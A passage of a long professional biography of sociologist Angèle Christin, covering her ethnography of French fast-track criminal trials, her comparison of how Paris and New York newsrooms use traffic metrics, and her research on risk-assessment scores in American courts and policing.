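# Angèle Christin: a professional biography, from French criminal courts to Stanford

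## Training in Paris and a study of fast-track criminal hearings, to 2008

Angèle Christin is a French sociologist who studies how numbers, algorithms and artificial intelligence change people's work. She is an associate professor of communication at Stanford University, with a courtesy appointment in sociology, and a senior fellow of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford University's *Angele Christin* page also lists her as a Richard E. Guggenhime Faculty Scholar. She has studied web newsrooms, criminal courts and the business of social media influencers, according to Stanford HAI's *Angèle Christin* page. She began with French criminal justice, which she worked on before starting her doctorate, according to La Vie des idées' *Angèle Christin* page, and the resulting book appeared in 2008.

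Christin trained first in Paris, at the École normale supérieure, a small and very selective state school. She told Park in *Four Questions for Angèle Christin* that while there she "pretty much circled around the holy trinity of Bourdieu, Boltanski, and Latour". These three French sociologists had large followings and disagreed about what sociologists should study.

Pierre Bourdieu argued that people act within fields, which are social arenas, such as journalism or the law, with their own rules, rivalries and rewards. What someone does in a field depends on their position in it and on habits they have absorbed, often without noticing. In *De la « politique publique » à la pratique des comparutions immédiates* (2014), the political scientist Thomas Léonard applies this idea to French prosecutors. He argues that a prosecutor who sends a suspect to an immediate trial may explain that the man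 is a danger to society, but the decision also sets the prosecutor apart from colleagues who prefer slower procedures. It can also strengthen alliances, whether or not the prosecutor has either effect in mind.

Luc Boltanski, who had worked with Bourdieu and then broke with him, thought this approach gave too little weight to the reasons people offer. In a dispute, people criticise and justify by appealing to different ideas of what is fair. Boltanski wanted sociologists to map those appeals and stop treating them as a cover for something else. Bruno Latour, known for studying scientists in their laboratories, asked sociologists to follow things as well as people, because instruments, forms and files also shape decisions.

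A young researcher could test any of these ideas in a courthouse by ethnography, which means research by long observation of people in their own setting, usually with interviews. Christin did so as a master's student. She spent a year in a criminal court on the outskirts of Paris, according to Stanford STS's *Faculty Spotlight*, a profile from the university's programme in science, technology and society. She wanted to know how judges and prosecutors made decisions about defendants, and how racial bias entered into them. (Léonard places her research in courts, in the plural, of the Paris region, so she may have observed more than one.)

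Halfway through the year she came across Latour's book on law, published in French in 2002 and in English in 2009 as *The Making of Law*. Latour had followed legal files through France's highest administrative court. Christin loved the book's focus on the material side of judging, and it gave her own project a direction. It would have suited the hearings she was studying, because the judges in them have not investigated the cases themselves and have learned nearly everything they know about the defendant from papers they received within the past few hours.

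### From police custody to sentence

Those hearings follow a procedure called *comparution immédiate*, or "immediate appearance", in which a court tries a suspect straight after police custody. The police typically hold the suspect for 24 or 48 hours, and the prosecutor's office then decides how to handle the case.

That choice usually falls to a deputy prosecutor. Three law students at Nanterre, Bel Haj, Cordonnier and Monty, set out the legal conditions in *Étude sur la comparution immédiate, procédure pourvoyeuse d'incarcération*, a report for France's inspectorate of places of detention. The offence must carry a maximum of at least two years in prison, or six months if the police caught the suspect in the act. The evidence must be sufficient and the case ready for trial. The prosecutor must also believe that the circumstances justify an immediate appearance, a condition that leaves a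 great deal to judgement. If the court cannot sit that day, the prosecutor can ask a separate judge to keep the suspect in detention until the third working day at the latest.

Before the hearing, a "rapid social inquiry" is made into the suspect's background. *L'enquête rapide de personnalité*, a study of three court districts in the Paris region, traces the inquiry to a law of 6 July 1989 that made it compulsory. The sociologist Lara Mahi spent a year observing fast-track trials in Paris. In *Une sanitarisation du pénal ?* (2015), she describes how social workers and psychologists from an association interview the suspect in a booth at the prosecutor's office, hours or only minutes before the trial. They fill in a two-page form on family, housing, work and health, then telephone relatives, employers or doctors to check the answers. One presiding judge told Mahi that when the form doesn't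 say "verified", the judges suspect the statement is untrue. In the same few hours the suspect meets a defence lawyer, often a duty lawyer they have never met before.

Mahi divides the hearing into twelve moments, and one case from her notes illustrates the sequence. A man is charged with attempting to steal a bicycle. The presiding judge, sitting with two colleagues, checks his identity, reads out the charge and asks whether he wants to be tried immediately or needs time to prepare a defence. He chooses an immediate trial. The judge skims his record of about thirty convictions and turns to what French magistrats call "personality", meaning work, home, family and health. The man says he has HIV and diabetes and a year left to live. The judge, reading from the social inquiry, complains that part of it is illegible.

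The hearing then turns to the facts. Witnesses had seen the man hitting a bicycle lock with an iron bar just after midnight. He says he was angry after a failed job interview and never wanted the bicycle. If there had been a victim in court, the victim's lawyer would have spoken next. The prosecutor asks for two years and immediate imprisonment, the defence lawyer asks for leniency, and the defendant has the last word. After a break, the judges give him twelve months, six of them suspended. He walks out because they have not issued a *mandat de dépôt*, the order that sends a person directly from the courtroom to prison.

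Mahi reports that such trials rarely last more than half an hour. There are no national statistics on their length, but the regional crime observatory ORDCS (2016) followed five months of cases in Marseille. Bel Haj and colleagues quote its average of 29 minutes per case, including six for the prosecutor's closing speech and six for the defence lawyer's. The Marseille court gave 77 per cent of the people it convicted prison sentences that were not fully suspended, and it ordered immediate imprisonment in 69 per cent of those sentences.

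A defendant can ask for more time but risks waiting for trial in detention, as nearly 62 per cent of those who asked for a delay did in 2016. Bel Haj and colleagues also cite a study of five courts by Virginie Gautron and Jean-Noël Retière, which found that a prison term was 8.4 times as probable on the fast track as in an ordinary hearing. But prosecutors choose the cases for the fast track and may well choose those where they already expect prison, so this figure is weak evidence of the procedure's own effect.

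### An old procedure in a period of growth

Bel Haj and colleagues rely on Christin's book for the origins of the procedure. In the fast-growing towns of the nineteenth century, prosecutors saw more and more thefts and assaults that the police had interrupted. They feared that suspects who received a simple summons would never turn up, but they did not want to overload pre-trial investigation by detaining them all. So they improvised a procedure outside the law, with one interrogation right after the arrest and a trial within days. A law of 20 May 1863 made it official for suspects the police had caught in the act.

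A law of 2 February 1981 added a rapid route for other offences, and a law of 10 June 1983 replaced both routes with *comparution immédiate*. Bel Haj and colleagues write that the new procedure no longer required the police to have caught the suspect in the act. Léonard, however, records an extension of its scope in 1986, and a law of September that year reopened the fast track to cases built on an ordinary preliminary inquiry. A law of 9 September 2002 raised the maximum sentence for eligible offences from seven years in prison to ten.

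In 2000, Belgium created a procedure similar to the French one. Two years later, its constitutional court found that the law, which allowed between four and seven days, gave defendants too little time to prepare. In France, Bel Haj and colleagues note, a defendant who doesn't request a delay has barely 48 hours.

Christin's research belongs to a period in which the French courts were using the fast track much more. The justice ministry supplied the yearly counts in reply to a parliamentary question from Ciotti (2010), *Question écrite n° 80365*:

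| Year | Fast-track cases |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 38,269 |
| 2003 | 42,026 |
| 2004 | 43,099 |
| 2005 | 46,601 |
| 2006 | 45,416 |
| 2007 | 46,233 |
| 2008 | 45,369 |

Léonard's figures for 2002 and 2003 differ by a few dozen cases. He also gives a figure of 31,695 for 2001, which means that cases grew by about 47 per cent by 2005, while France's population grew by about 3 per cent. The most recent official count in Bel Haj and colleagues' report is 58,222, for 2021.

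Léonard doubts that the law of 2002, the obvious explanation, is enough to account for the increase. The law was in force for only the last third of that year, yet the count rose by 6,594. If the law had caused the whole increase, a full year of it should have brought the total to around 53,000, but the 2003 figure was far lower. An earlier extension, in 1995, was followed by five years of decline. He concludes that one has to look at what prosecutors do in particular places, and at the judges, police and journalists around them.

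### The article and the book

Christin's first publication from these years was a 2006 article in the journal *Genèses* about lay jurors and professional judges, "Jurys populaires et juges professionnels en France. Ou comment approcher le jugement pénal", listed in Farcy's *Bibliographie de l'histoire de la justice française (1789-2011)*. At that time, citizens in France sat as jurors only in the assize courts, which tried the gravest crimes. Professional judges alone decided lesser offences, including every fast-track case. The second half of the title, "or how to approach penal judgement", concerns a question of method that was relevant to Christin's plan to study sentencing by direct observation.

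La Découverte published the book, *Comparutions immédiates: Enquête sur une pratique judiciaire* ("an inquiry into a judicial practice"), in 2008. Mahi cites its opening pages, together with work by the sociologists Benoit Bastard and Christian Mouhanna, for the idea of a *justice d'urgence*, or emergency justice, in which courts hear defendants in quick succession and often send them to prison. Bel Haj and colleagues draw on the book for the history of the prosecutors' improvisation before 1863. According to that history, the pressure to keep cases moving dates from the very start of the procedure, long before complaints about overloaded modern courts. None of these citations reports Christin's conclusion on racial bias, the question she had brought to the court, and other researchers' findings don't establish what she concluded.

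Léonard lists the book among the existing studies of the fast track and observes that they all deal with large courts, in Lyon, Toulouse and, in Christin's case, the Paris region. Yet growth after 2001 was strongest in small and medium-sized courts, and it varied between courts in ways that an observer in one courthouse outside Paris could not have seen. Bourg-en-Bresse, a town between Lyon and the Swiss border, went from 26 fast-track cases in 2000 to 413 in 2006. Lure, in eastern France, had 28 cases from 2000 to 2002 and 30 from 2007 to 2009.

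### What one court can show

In the big cities, one court may be a fair guide to the rest, since ORDCS found that practice in Marseille resembled what observers had seen elsewhere, with defendants who were largely isolated and poor. An older complaint is that courtroom observation is merely subjective. The justice ministry made this complaint about a report by a civil-rights group in Lyon whose members had sat in on fast-track hearings. In a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the ministry called the report interesting testimony but stressed that it rested on the impressions of people with no particular legal knowledge. A sociologist who stays for a year is better placed than those observers, but she still can't tell from watching alone whether a pattern she notices would hold up if she counted cases.

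Between September 2010 and August 2011, Mahi followed 342 trials of 376 defendants at the Paris court and wrote down what everyone said. She then coded the 290 convictions into a database of 33 variables. Nearly half of the people convicted were foreigners, nearly half had no job, and more than one in five were homeless.

Mahi's main finding is that defendants under medical care were more likely to stay out of prison, while sick defendants without care more often went there directly. It comes from regressions (statistical models that separate the influence of several factors) on the 290 convictions. Two cases she watched fit the pattern, though they can't establish it, especially since one involved violence and the other a damaged bicycle. The man with the iron bar was taking his medicine and went home. Another man with HIV, on trial for a violent theft, told the judges that he had chosen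 not to take treatment, and they gave him a year and sent him straight to prison. Treatment probably affected sentences because judges, according to her notes, asked about it whenever a defendant mentioned an illness.

In *La couleur du jugement* (2007), a quantitative study of race and sentencing, Jobard and Névanen collected judgments from 1965 to 2005 at one court in the outer suburbs of Paris, all for insulting, resisting or assaulting police officers. They sorted defendants by surname and place of birth. Those in the "Maghrebi" and "Black" groups went to prison at about twice the rate of those in the "European" group, and for longer. When Jobard and Névanen took other factors into account, the difference in sentencing seemed to come from the court punishing its "usual clients" more heavily, since both minority groups were overrepresented among them. This explanation fit the police officers'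 own decisions to claim damages less well.

This doesn't clear the system of bias, and I think it would be wrong to read it that way.

 

A court's "usual clients" are people whom police and prosecutors have brought before it many times, so any bias in those earlier decisions reaches the judge as a criminal record or a type of procedure. Jobard and Névanen point to the research of René Lévy, who examined 538 files of people arrested in the act in Paris between 1979 and 1981. Police were more likely to send suspects before the prosecutor if they had labelled them "North African", and other differences between the cases did not explain this. Lévy had also accompanied police at work, and he found the same group already overrepresented at the moment of arrest, before any file existed.

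## The doctorate at Princeton and the EHESS, and the newsroom study, 2008–2020

For her doctorate, Christin shifted her research from criminal courts to journalism. Her thesis, "Clicks or Pulitzers? Web Journalists and their Work in the United States and France", was about audience metrics, the live counts of clicks, readers and shares that news websites show to their journalists and editors. According to her biography in *Living in the Market*, she received the doctorate in 2014 from Princeton University and the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school for the social sciences. Stanford University lists only Princeton. Neither source mentions a joint degree, so the EHESS's formal role is unclear.

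Christin told Park that at Princeton she "absorbed everything" that Paul DiMaggio, Viviana Zelizer and Kim Scheppele would teach. DiMaggio is best known for arguing with Walter Powell in 1983 that organisations in the same field tend to grow alike, partly because they copy one another when they are unsure what to do. Zelizer has shown that people treat equal sums of money differently depending on where the money came from and what it is for. Scheppele works on law and constitutions, which is closer to Christin's earlier subject. Christin didn't tell Park what she took from each of them, but the newsroom study clearly resembles DiMaggio's and Zelizer's work. She asked whether websites that use the same software grow alike, and she found that the same number of clicks could mean different things to different people.

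While still a doctoral student, Christin wrote a short book with Étienne Ollion, *La sociologie aux États-Unis aujourd'hui* ("Sociology in the United States today"). La Découverte published it in 2012 in Repères, its series of introductory books. It introduced French readers to recent trends in the theories and methods of American sociology. Christin had by then studied in both countries, and she later told Park that American graduate students have more time and space than French ones to explore outside their specialty.

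### Two newsrooms with the same software

The newsroom research led to an article, Christin's *Counting Clicks* (2018), and a book, Christin's *Metrics at Work* (2020). Both compare one news website in New York with one in Paris. Møller Hartley (2020), in her review *Metrics at work*, dates the fieldwork to 2011–2015. According to CNRS's *Metrics at Work*, a page from France's national research centre, it took four years and included more than a hundred interviews with journalists. (Stiglich (2021), another reviewer, gives five years, probably counting both the first and the last.)

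Christin had started with a broader study. In *When it comes to chasing clicks* (2014), an article for Harvard's Nieman Foundation, she reported more than 400 hours of observation at six online publications. She compared what editors and writers told her about their work with what they did at their computers, and the two often differed. Many writers said they didn't care about page views, yet they almost always checked whether they were on the list of the ten most-read articles, which interviews alone would not have revealed. Some resisted their editors' pressure with small tricks, such as writing one piece of clickbait in every five articles to "reset the scale".

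She gave her two main sites invented names, The Notebook and LaPlace. Bastin (2021), in *Le public et ses algorithmes*, identifies them as Slate and Rue89. A former editor of *The New Republic* founded Slate in 1996, with money from Microsoft, as an online rival to *The New Yorker*. The Washington Post bought Slate in the early 2000s. Former journalists from the left-wing daily *Libération* created Rue89 on Slate's model. They wanted journalists, experts and amateurs to have a voice on the site, and they called the amateurs "neighbours". The magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* bought Rue89 in 2011, the year Christin's fieldwork began.

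Sites like these needed traffic to survive. In a 2015 essay for the London School of Economics (LSE), Christin explained that a few famous newspapers could charge online readers, but most news sites still relied on advertising revenue, which depended on how many people visited each month. Both newsrooms tracked their visitors with Chartbeat, a program that by 2014 had more than 3,000 client sites in 35 countries. Such tools show how many people are reading each article, how long they stay and how they found it.

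The two sites adapted to the pursuit of clicks in similar ways. As Bastin recounts, both published more articles, used amateurs to do so, and hired young journalists who produced more and asked for less. Both also created new jobs, such as managing the site's social media community or choosing headlines and keywords to attract visitors from search engines. Their office furniture was similar too. But despite the similar software and business models, the journalists treated the traffic numbers differently.

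### Who watched the clicks

The Paris writers fixated on their traffic numbers far more than the New York writers did. This was unexpected, because the French state subsidises the press heavily, which leaves French newsrooms under less commercial pressure than American ones. "You would expect French journalists to be much more anti-clicks", Christin said in Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018).

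In New York, the editors used Chartbeat to guide their decisions. They set traffic goals and moved the culture section towards criticism of television series, which drew more readers than opera. They also used traffic figures to settle decisions that affected the site's financial future. Bastin compares this with what the historian Theodore Porter called trust in numbers, in which a figure makes a decision look neutral and impersonal, and so harder to contest. Zilberstein's *What Does A 'Click' Count For* quotes one editor who told Christin, "the more we publish, the more readers we get". The staff writers instead judged their articles by what colleagues thought of them, and some ignored the emails that reported how their pieces had done.

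The Paris editors kept an eye on the figures but preferred to rely on their own sense of the audience. One told Christin that constant attention to Chartbeat leads to choices that may be bad for a publication's identity, such as "degrading" articles about celebrities or animals. The writers looked at the program all the time, though they called it "hell" and were cynical about the subjects that reliably drew readers, including sex and the former president Nicolas Sarkozy. Some told Christin that high or low numbers affected their mood at work or what they chose to report, according to The Society Pages.

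Zilberstein gives the example of an article that gets 10,000 clicks to show how the same figure could mean different things. A writer in New York may see a business success that has no bearing on whether the article is any good. A writer in Paris may take the clicks as evidence of having communicated well and taught the public about an issue that matters. Their editors would probably differ too. The New York editor has a reason to commission more on the subject, while the Paris editor may worry about where commissioning articles on that basis would lead.

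Christin uses the term "algorithmic publics" for the pictures of their readers that journalists form from traffic figures, including what sort of people the clicks represent and how much those people matter. Journalists in New York saw a segmented market, which interested the business side but which writers could safely ignore. In Paris, journalists saw their readers partly as a market and partly as a body of citizens, and those who wanted to take part in public life couldn't easily dismiss the citizens.

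### From the history of the press to the newsroom floor

To explain the difference, Christin starts with the history of journalism as a field in Bourdieu's sense. American journalists professionalized early and kept the business side at a distance. Zilberstein cites Herbert Gans's 1979 study of American newsrooms, which described "walls of separation" between editorial and marketing staff. Circulation was the marketing department's concern. Christin quotes the historian Robert Darnton, who worked at *The New York Times* in the 1960s: "We really wrote for one another."

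French journalists, by contrast, had seen themselves since around 1900 as intellectuals who took part in political debate and guided public opinion, in Zilberstein's account. They disliked circulation figures as a form of market pressure, but also took a large readership as a sign that the public was listening. In Bastin's summary, the two countries were more alike in the profession's best years, when journalists in both thought that only their peers could judge their work. He places the split later, when measurement arrived online and the French had weaker professional norms to resist it. In both reviewers' accounts, American journalists were better able to resist their readers' preferences.

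Commercial pressure grew in both countries from the 1980s, as media companies became more accountable to financial markets. The web first raised hopes of a more open public debate, then brought competition from blogs and for online advertising. According to Møller Hartley, financial trouble after 2008 pushed both newsrooms further towards judging articles by clicks. The older traditions still affected how each newsroom did this.

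The last step in the explanation is how each office was organised. The Notebook had a clear hierarchy, with separate roles and explicit rules for writers, editors and managers. Writers of long, slow articles had more prestige than those who wrote quick blog posts for traffic, and the layout of the office and the website kept the two kinds of work apart. Christin calls this bureaucratic power. Staff writers could leave the traffic numbers to the editors, whose job was to watch them.

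At LaPlace, authority was diffuse and roles overlapped. Stiglich writes that each journalist more or less had to work out what counted as a good performance. Christin calls this disciplinary power, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for control that works because people learn to monitor and correct themselves. Chartbeat probably had such a hold there because writers had no clear standard from above and could use its figures, updated by the second, to judge how they were doing.

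### The article, the book and the prize

*Counting Clicks* came out in March 2018 in the *American Journal of Sociology*, one of the discipline's leading journals. Christin used the two newsrooms to show that cultural differences can survive, and even reproduce themselves, as organisations' technology becomes more similar. Sociologists had often argued that metrics make organisations more alike.

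She also told Stanford News that the time readers spend on an article might be a better measure than clicks for journalists who want to influence public debate. She thought clickbait could pay for better work if a site had one team chasing traffic and another doing investigations, as BuzzFeed was then trying to do. In 2014 she had been more cautious, writing that no single strategy for handling metrics would suit every publication.

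*Metrics at Work*, published by Princeton University Press, covers the longer history of the two sites and adds a chapter on pay and freelance careers. Pay and job status mattered because metrics didn't put equal pressure on everyone in each office. Stiglich reports that journalists without secure jobs, and those in sections that colleagues considered less serious, constantly needed traffic figures to prove their worth. People with stable posts in prestigious sections could treat the same figures as a commercial matter that didn't concern them.

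In 2022 the book shared the Viviana Zelizer Best Book Award with Rebecca Elliott's *Underwater*, a study of flood insurance and climate change, according to Economic Sociology and Political Economy (2024). The American Sociological Association's economic sociology section gives the award and named it in 2003 after Zelizer, the section's first elected chair, according to Economic Sociology and Political Economy's *Viviana Zelizer receives two highest awards from the American Sociological Association* (2023). Zelizer had taught Christin, but she was not on the committee that chose the book. The American Sociological Association's *Accounts Summer 2022* (2022) lists the committee's four members, chaired by Klaus Weber.

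In France, Olivier Alexandre reviewed the book in the journal *Sociologie*, and Christin was a guest by video at a CNRS seminar in November 2020.

Reviewers generally admired the fieldwork but wanted more analysis. Møller Hartley found the theory thin. Christin uses Bourdieu to set out the history of the two countries, but Møller Hartley thought she could also have used him to study the newsrooms, by asking whether clicks had changed what earns a journalist standing among colleagues. Møller Hartley also found algorithmic publics a catchy concept that needed more development. If journalists mostly read old national attitudes into new data, it isn't clear what the algorithmic part changes. Zilberstein similarly wanted to know what kind of people journalists had in mind when they called their readers' tastes "trashy", and whether they thought themselves better than those people.

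Møller Hartley also asked how this affected the news itself. According to the publisher's description, the book shows how the differences affected the news produced in each country, and the culture section's turn from opera to television is some evidence of that. But she was still left wondering how the two ways of interpreting metrics lead to different journalism. Answering that would take a systematic comparison of the articles, alongside observation of their writers.

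Bastin noted that the book hardly covers the design of the algorithms. He also thought Christin had not gone on to ask the political question of how traffic figures affect the idea of the public that journalists claim to represent. The first gap seems less serious, since Christin set out to study how people used the software, and both newsrooms used the same program.

### Two websites and two countries

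Bastin's main objection is that two websites can't easily represent two national traditions. Rue89's founders came from *Libération*, a paper that had always been at the margins of French journalism. Slate found and kept an audience, whereas Rue89 never reached a comparable position in France and ended up as a section of its new owner's website. Bastin suspects that the results would have been very different if Christin had chosen Mediapart, a French site founded in the same year as Rue89. His suspicion is reasonable, because Mediapart relies on subscriptions and carries no advertising, so its writers have had much less reason to watch the daily traffic.

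Christin's earlier findings strengthen the objection. In the 2014 article, she wrote that journalists' reactions to metrics depend on the site's size, age, finances, editorial line and management style, the age of its staff, whether they came from print or the web, and the country. Slate and Rue89 differed in several of these. She also wrote that journalists were especially likely to have conflicted feelings about clicks at publications with high ambitions and unstable finances. That describes Rue89 well, but it would fit a struggling American start-up equally well. She added that the conflict was more striking in France, but a comparison of two sites can't separate the effect of being French from the effect of being short of money.

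LaPlace's loose organisation raises the same difficulty. Christin connects it with the weaker division of labour in French journalism, but young companies are often informal in any country. If LaPlace was informal because it was new, part of the apparent national difference is a difference between an established publication and a new one.

Research outside the two capitals also makes it hard to speak of a single French or American response. In *Endure, Invest, Ignore*, Powers and Vera-Zambrano interviewed journalists in Toulouse and Seattle about economic constraints and new technology. They found the same three reactions in both cities: some journalists endured the changes, some embraced them as a professional opportunity and some ignored them. The interviews covered much more than clicks, and the mix of reactions may still differ between the countries. In *Explaining the formation of online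 news*, the same researchers note that comparisons of French and American journalism usually look at national media, as Christin's did.

Two newsrooms are enough to refute the idea that the same software must produce the same behaviour, because one clear exception disproves it. Christin's historical account also gives a plausible reason why the French writers cared more about their clicks. Money alone does not explain this, since commercial pressure was supposedly weaker in France. The evidence that most French web journalists felt as the staff of Rue89 did is much weaker. A better test would add a financially secure French site and an insecure American one. The case for national tradition would be much stronger if writers at the French site still fixated on their clicks while those at the American site cared little about them.

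## Postdoctoral work and risk scores in American courts, 2014–2021

After her doctorate, Christin returned to criminal justice to study how American courts use software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court. According to a biography by La Vie des idées, she held three postdoctoral posts at the same time. One was at the Data & Society Research Institute, a New York non-profit that the technology researcher danah boyd founded to study the social effects of data and automation. The others were at the New School for Social Research, also in New York, and the Fondation Maison des sciences de l'homme, a Paris foundation that supports the social sciences. The biography gives no dates or terms for the posts, but she probably held them between her doctorate in 2014 and her arrival at Stanford in 2016, the year implied by Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses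 to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Data & Society still lists her as an affiliate.

At Data & Society, Christin helped write a short introduction to predictive algorithms in criminal justice for a workshop on policing and civil rights. Christin, Rosenblat and boyd (2015), in *Data & Civil Rights*, identified four areas where the American system used them: bail and pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole, and juvenile justice. They noted that the tools use only a few facts about a person, such as previous offences, age, employment and drug history. For the same workshop, Brayne, Rosenblat and boyd (2015), in *Data & Civil Rights*, wrote a companion primer on predictive policing, the attempt to forecast where crimes will happen and who will commit them. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studies the police, later worked with Christin to compare the use of algorithms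 in policing and the criminal courts.

### How a defendant becomes a score

Most risk-assessment tools are much simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one working system that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The developers of a typical tool search past defendants' records for facts associated with a new arrest or a missed court date, and give each fact a number of points. When a new defendant arrives, a court officer collects the same facts from a background check and sometimes an interview, and the software adds up the points.

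Here is an invented tool with four questions, and an invented defendant aged 21:

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23? | Yes | 2 out of 2 |
| Any earlier conviction? | Yes | 1 out of 1 |
| Missed a court date in the past two years? | No | 0 out of 2 |
| Another case pending at the time of arrest? | No | 0 out of 1 |
| Total | | 3 out of 6 |

Suppose that 30 per cent of past defendants with three points missed court or had a new arrest, and that the developers call this "medium risk". The figure describes the group, so the judge can't learn from it whether this particular defendant will do either. Two years later, with the same record, he would score one point and might count as low risk, simply because he was older. Someone also has to decide where "medium" ends and "high" begins, which statistics can't settle because it depends on how one weighs jailing a harmless person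 against releasing a dangerous one.

One example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid scientists to develop. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence separately, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning those scores into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring.

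Tools of this kind predict only moderately better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy, on a standard measure, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if one picks at random a defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court and another who didn't, the first has the higher score roughly two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

Only twelve American jurisdictions had pretrial risk assessment tools at the turn of the century. By 2022, eleven states used them statewide, and 228 counties in other states also used them, according to figures cited in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024). Dozens of jurisdictions used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone in June 2026, according to Imai and colleagues.

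### Newsrooms and courts

Christin's first major article on these tools, "Algorithms in Practice", came out in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2017. It compared criminal courts with web newsrooms. For the newsrooms, she used her earlier fieldwork at three sites in Paris and two in New York, according to Stanford News. Starting in 2015, she studied four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, and interviewed judges, defence lawyers, probation officers and others.

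In both settings she found what sociologists call decoupling, a gap between what an organisation says it does with a tool and what its staff do with it. Managers liked to describe their organisations as modern and "data-driven". Newsroom managers had traffic software installed on every employee's computer, but writers in some newsrooms didn't open it, and a few avoided it on principle. In the courts, many judges and prosecutors didn't use risk scores, which supporters hoped would reduce racial bias and relieve crowded jails by identifying people whom judges could safely release.

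Some of this resistance was open criticism. Court staff distrusted tools that came from for-profit companies, and a former prosecutor told Christin that "the output is only as good as the input". Christin concluded, in comments to Stanford News, that technology changes things, "but perhaps not always as much as we think".

The comparison is useful because journalists and judges have little else in common. If both groups resist software, the explanation probably has more to do with professionals protecting their own judgement than with the particular program. But her newsroom research limits this argument. The Paris writers in *Metrics at Work* disliked their traffic software and watched it constantly, so a profession's hostility to a tool doesn't mean the tool has no influence on its members.

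### Police officers and judges

Christin's article with Brayne, "Technologies of Crime Prediction," appeared online in 2020 and in *Social Problems* in August 2021. It drew on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, the case for the software was that it was more objective and efficient than human discretion. Staff at both feared that it would make their skills less valuable and help managers watch them.

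They resisted in two main ways. One was foot-dragging, which means using a tool slowly, half-heartedly or not at all. The other was what Brayne and Christin call data obfuscation, which means making the data less clear and complete. In Esthappan's summary, the judges at the court, which was in a southern county, saw the scores as a check on their discretion and in effect ignored them. Court officers also sometimes "gamed" a tool by adjusting its inputs until the result matched their own opinion of the defendant.

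The two workplaces also differed. In a later account of the same research, *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (2020), Christin describes police software as a dragnet, which stores information about many people and places over time and also tracks the officers themselves. Court tools work more like triage, sorting people into risk categories so that the court can match them with jail, supervision or treatment. Legal professionals often found their tools mysterious, while police officers didn't find theirs especially opaque. Police departments also enforced the use of their software more strictly because they have a clear chain of command, while courts are more fragmented, especially where voters elect the judges.

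The article's boldest claim is that discretion persists under predictive tools but moves to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. If an officer games the score by counting a vague answer about employment as "unemployed", the judge sees a higher number but not the decision behind it. A defence lawyer can argue with a judge in open court, but may never learn that the officer had a choice.

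This is plausible, though one police department and one court are too few to show how common it is. It also depends on the tool. The PSA leaves an officer less room for interpretation because it relies on age and criminal records, and in Utah a computer system produces it automatically. But someone still has to write the local rules that turn a PSA score into a recommendation, so discretion may have moved there. Those rules affect every later case, and few defendants will know who wrote them.

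### What happens when judges see the score

Interviews and observation cannot fully establish that judges resist risk scores, because a judge may sincerely say she ignores a score that still influences her. Christin had met the same problem in newsrooms, with writers who claimed not to care about page views. Researchers could test for this influence by showing judges the score in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the others.

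Researchers did this with the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the score had a negligible effect on judges' decisions overall. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but this figure does not measure the score's influence, because judges who never saw it would have made many of the same decisions. The same caution applies to a national survey cited by Esthappan, in which 79 per cent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations.

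A larger trial in four Utah counties had different results. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests and found that judges were generally harsher than the PSA. They use the trial mainly to demonstrate a new method for evaluating decisions, but their raw figures also bear on Christin's claim. The percentages below are calculated from those figures. "Release" means the judge required no cash bail, even if something else kept the person in jail.

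| | Judges without the score | Judges with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, when the PSA favoured release | 20% | 28% |
| Released, when the PSA did not favour release | 15% | 16% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation for release made judges more likely to agree with it, by eight percentage points. With around 5,000 cases in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet judges who saw the score still required bail in 72 per cent of the cases where it favoured release, which is a lot of decoupling. Utah may also be a favourable setting for the tool, because judges there make this first decision from a paper file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers that could also influence them.

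Other evidence mostly supports Christin. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which builds on her 2017 article, found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. *Judging Risk* reports that judges vary widely in their use of risk assessment and are divided in their attitudes to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite one analysis of 22 studies that found less imprisonment where courts used the tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

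The timing of fieldwork also affects what a sociologist finds. Esthappan cites a study of Kentucky in which judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then, as official support faded, fell just as sharply. A sociologist visiting a Kentucky court might have written about enthusiastic adoption in the first year and foot-dragging later.

In interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, Esthappan found that they invoked risk scores selectively, often to justify a punitive decision. A judge facing a heavy caseload and an anxious public could cite a high score as a reason for strict conditions. The trials would largely fail to detect this because they compare decisions, not the reasons judges give for them, and a score could make a decision harder for the defendant to challenge without changing it.

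Resistance doesn't necessarily help defendants either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of a Virginia sentencing tool in which judges' departures from its advice were associated with longer sentences for black defendants. In another study, of pretrial release, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm they overruled. They seemed to notice useful details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people for having an address in another state, which predicted little. Christin's work explains why professionals want to keep their discretion, but whether they should depends on how they use it.

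### Studying a closed system through its users

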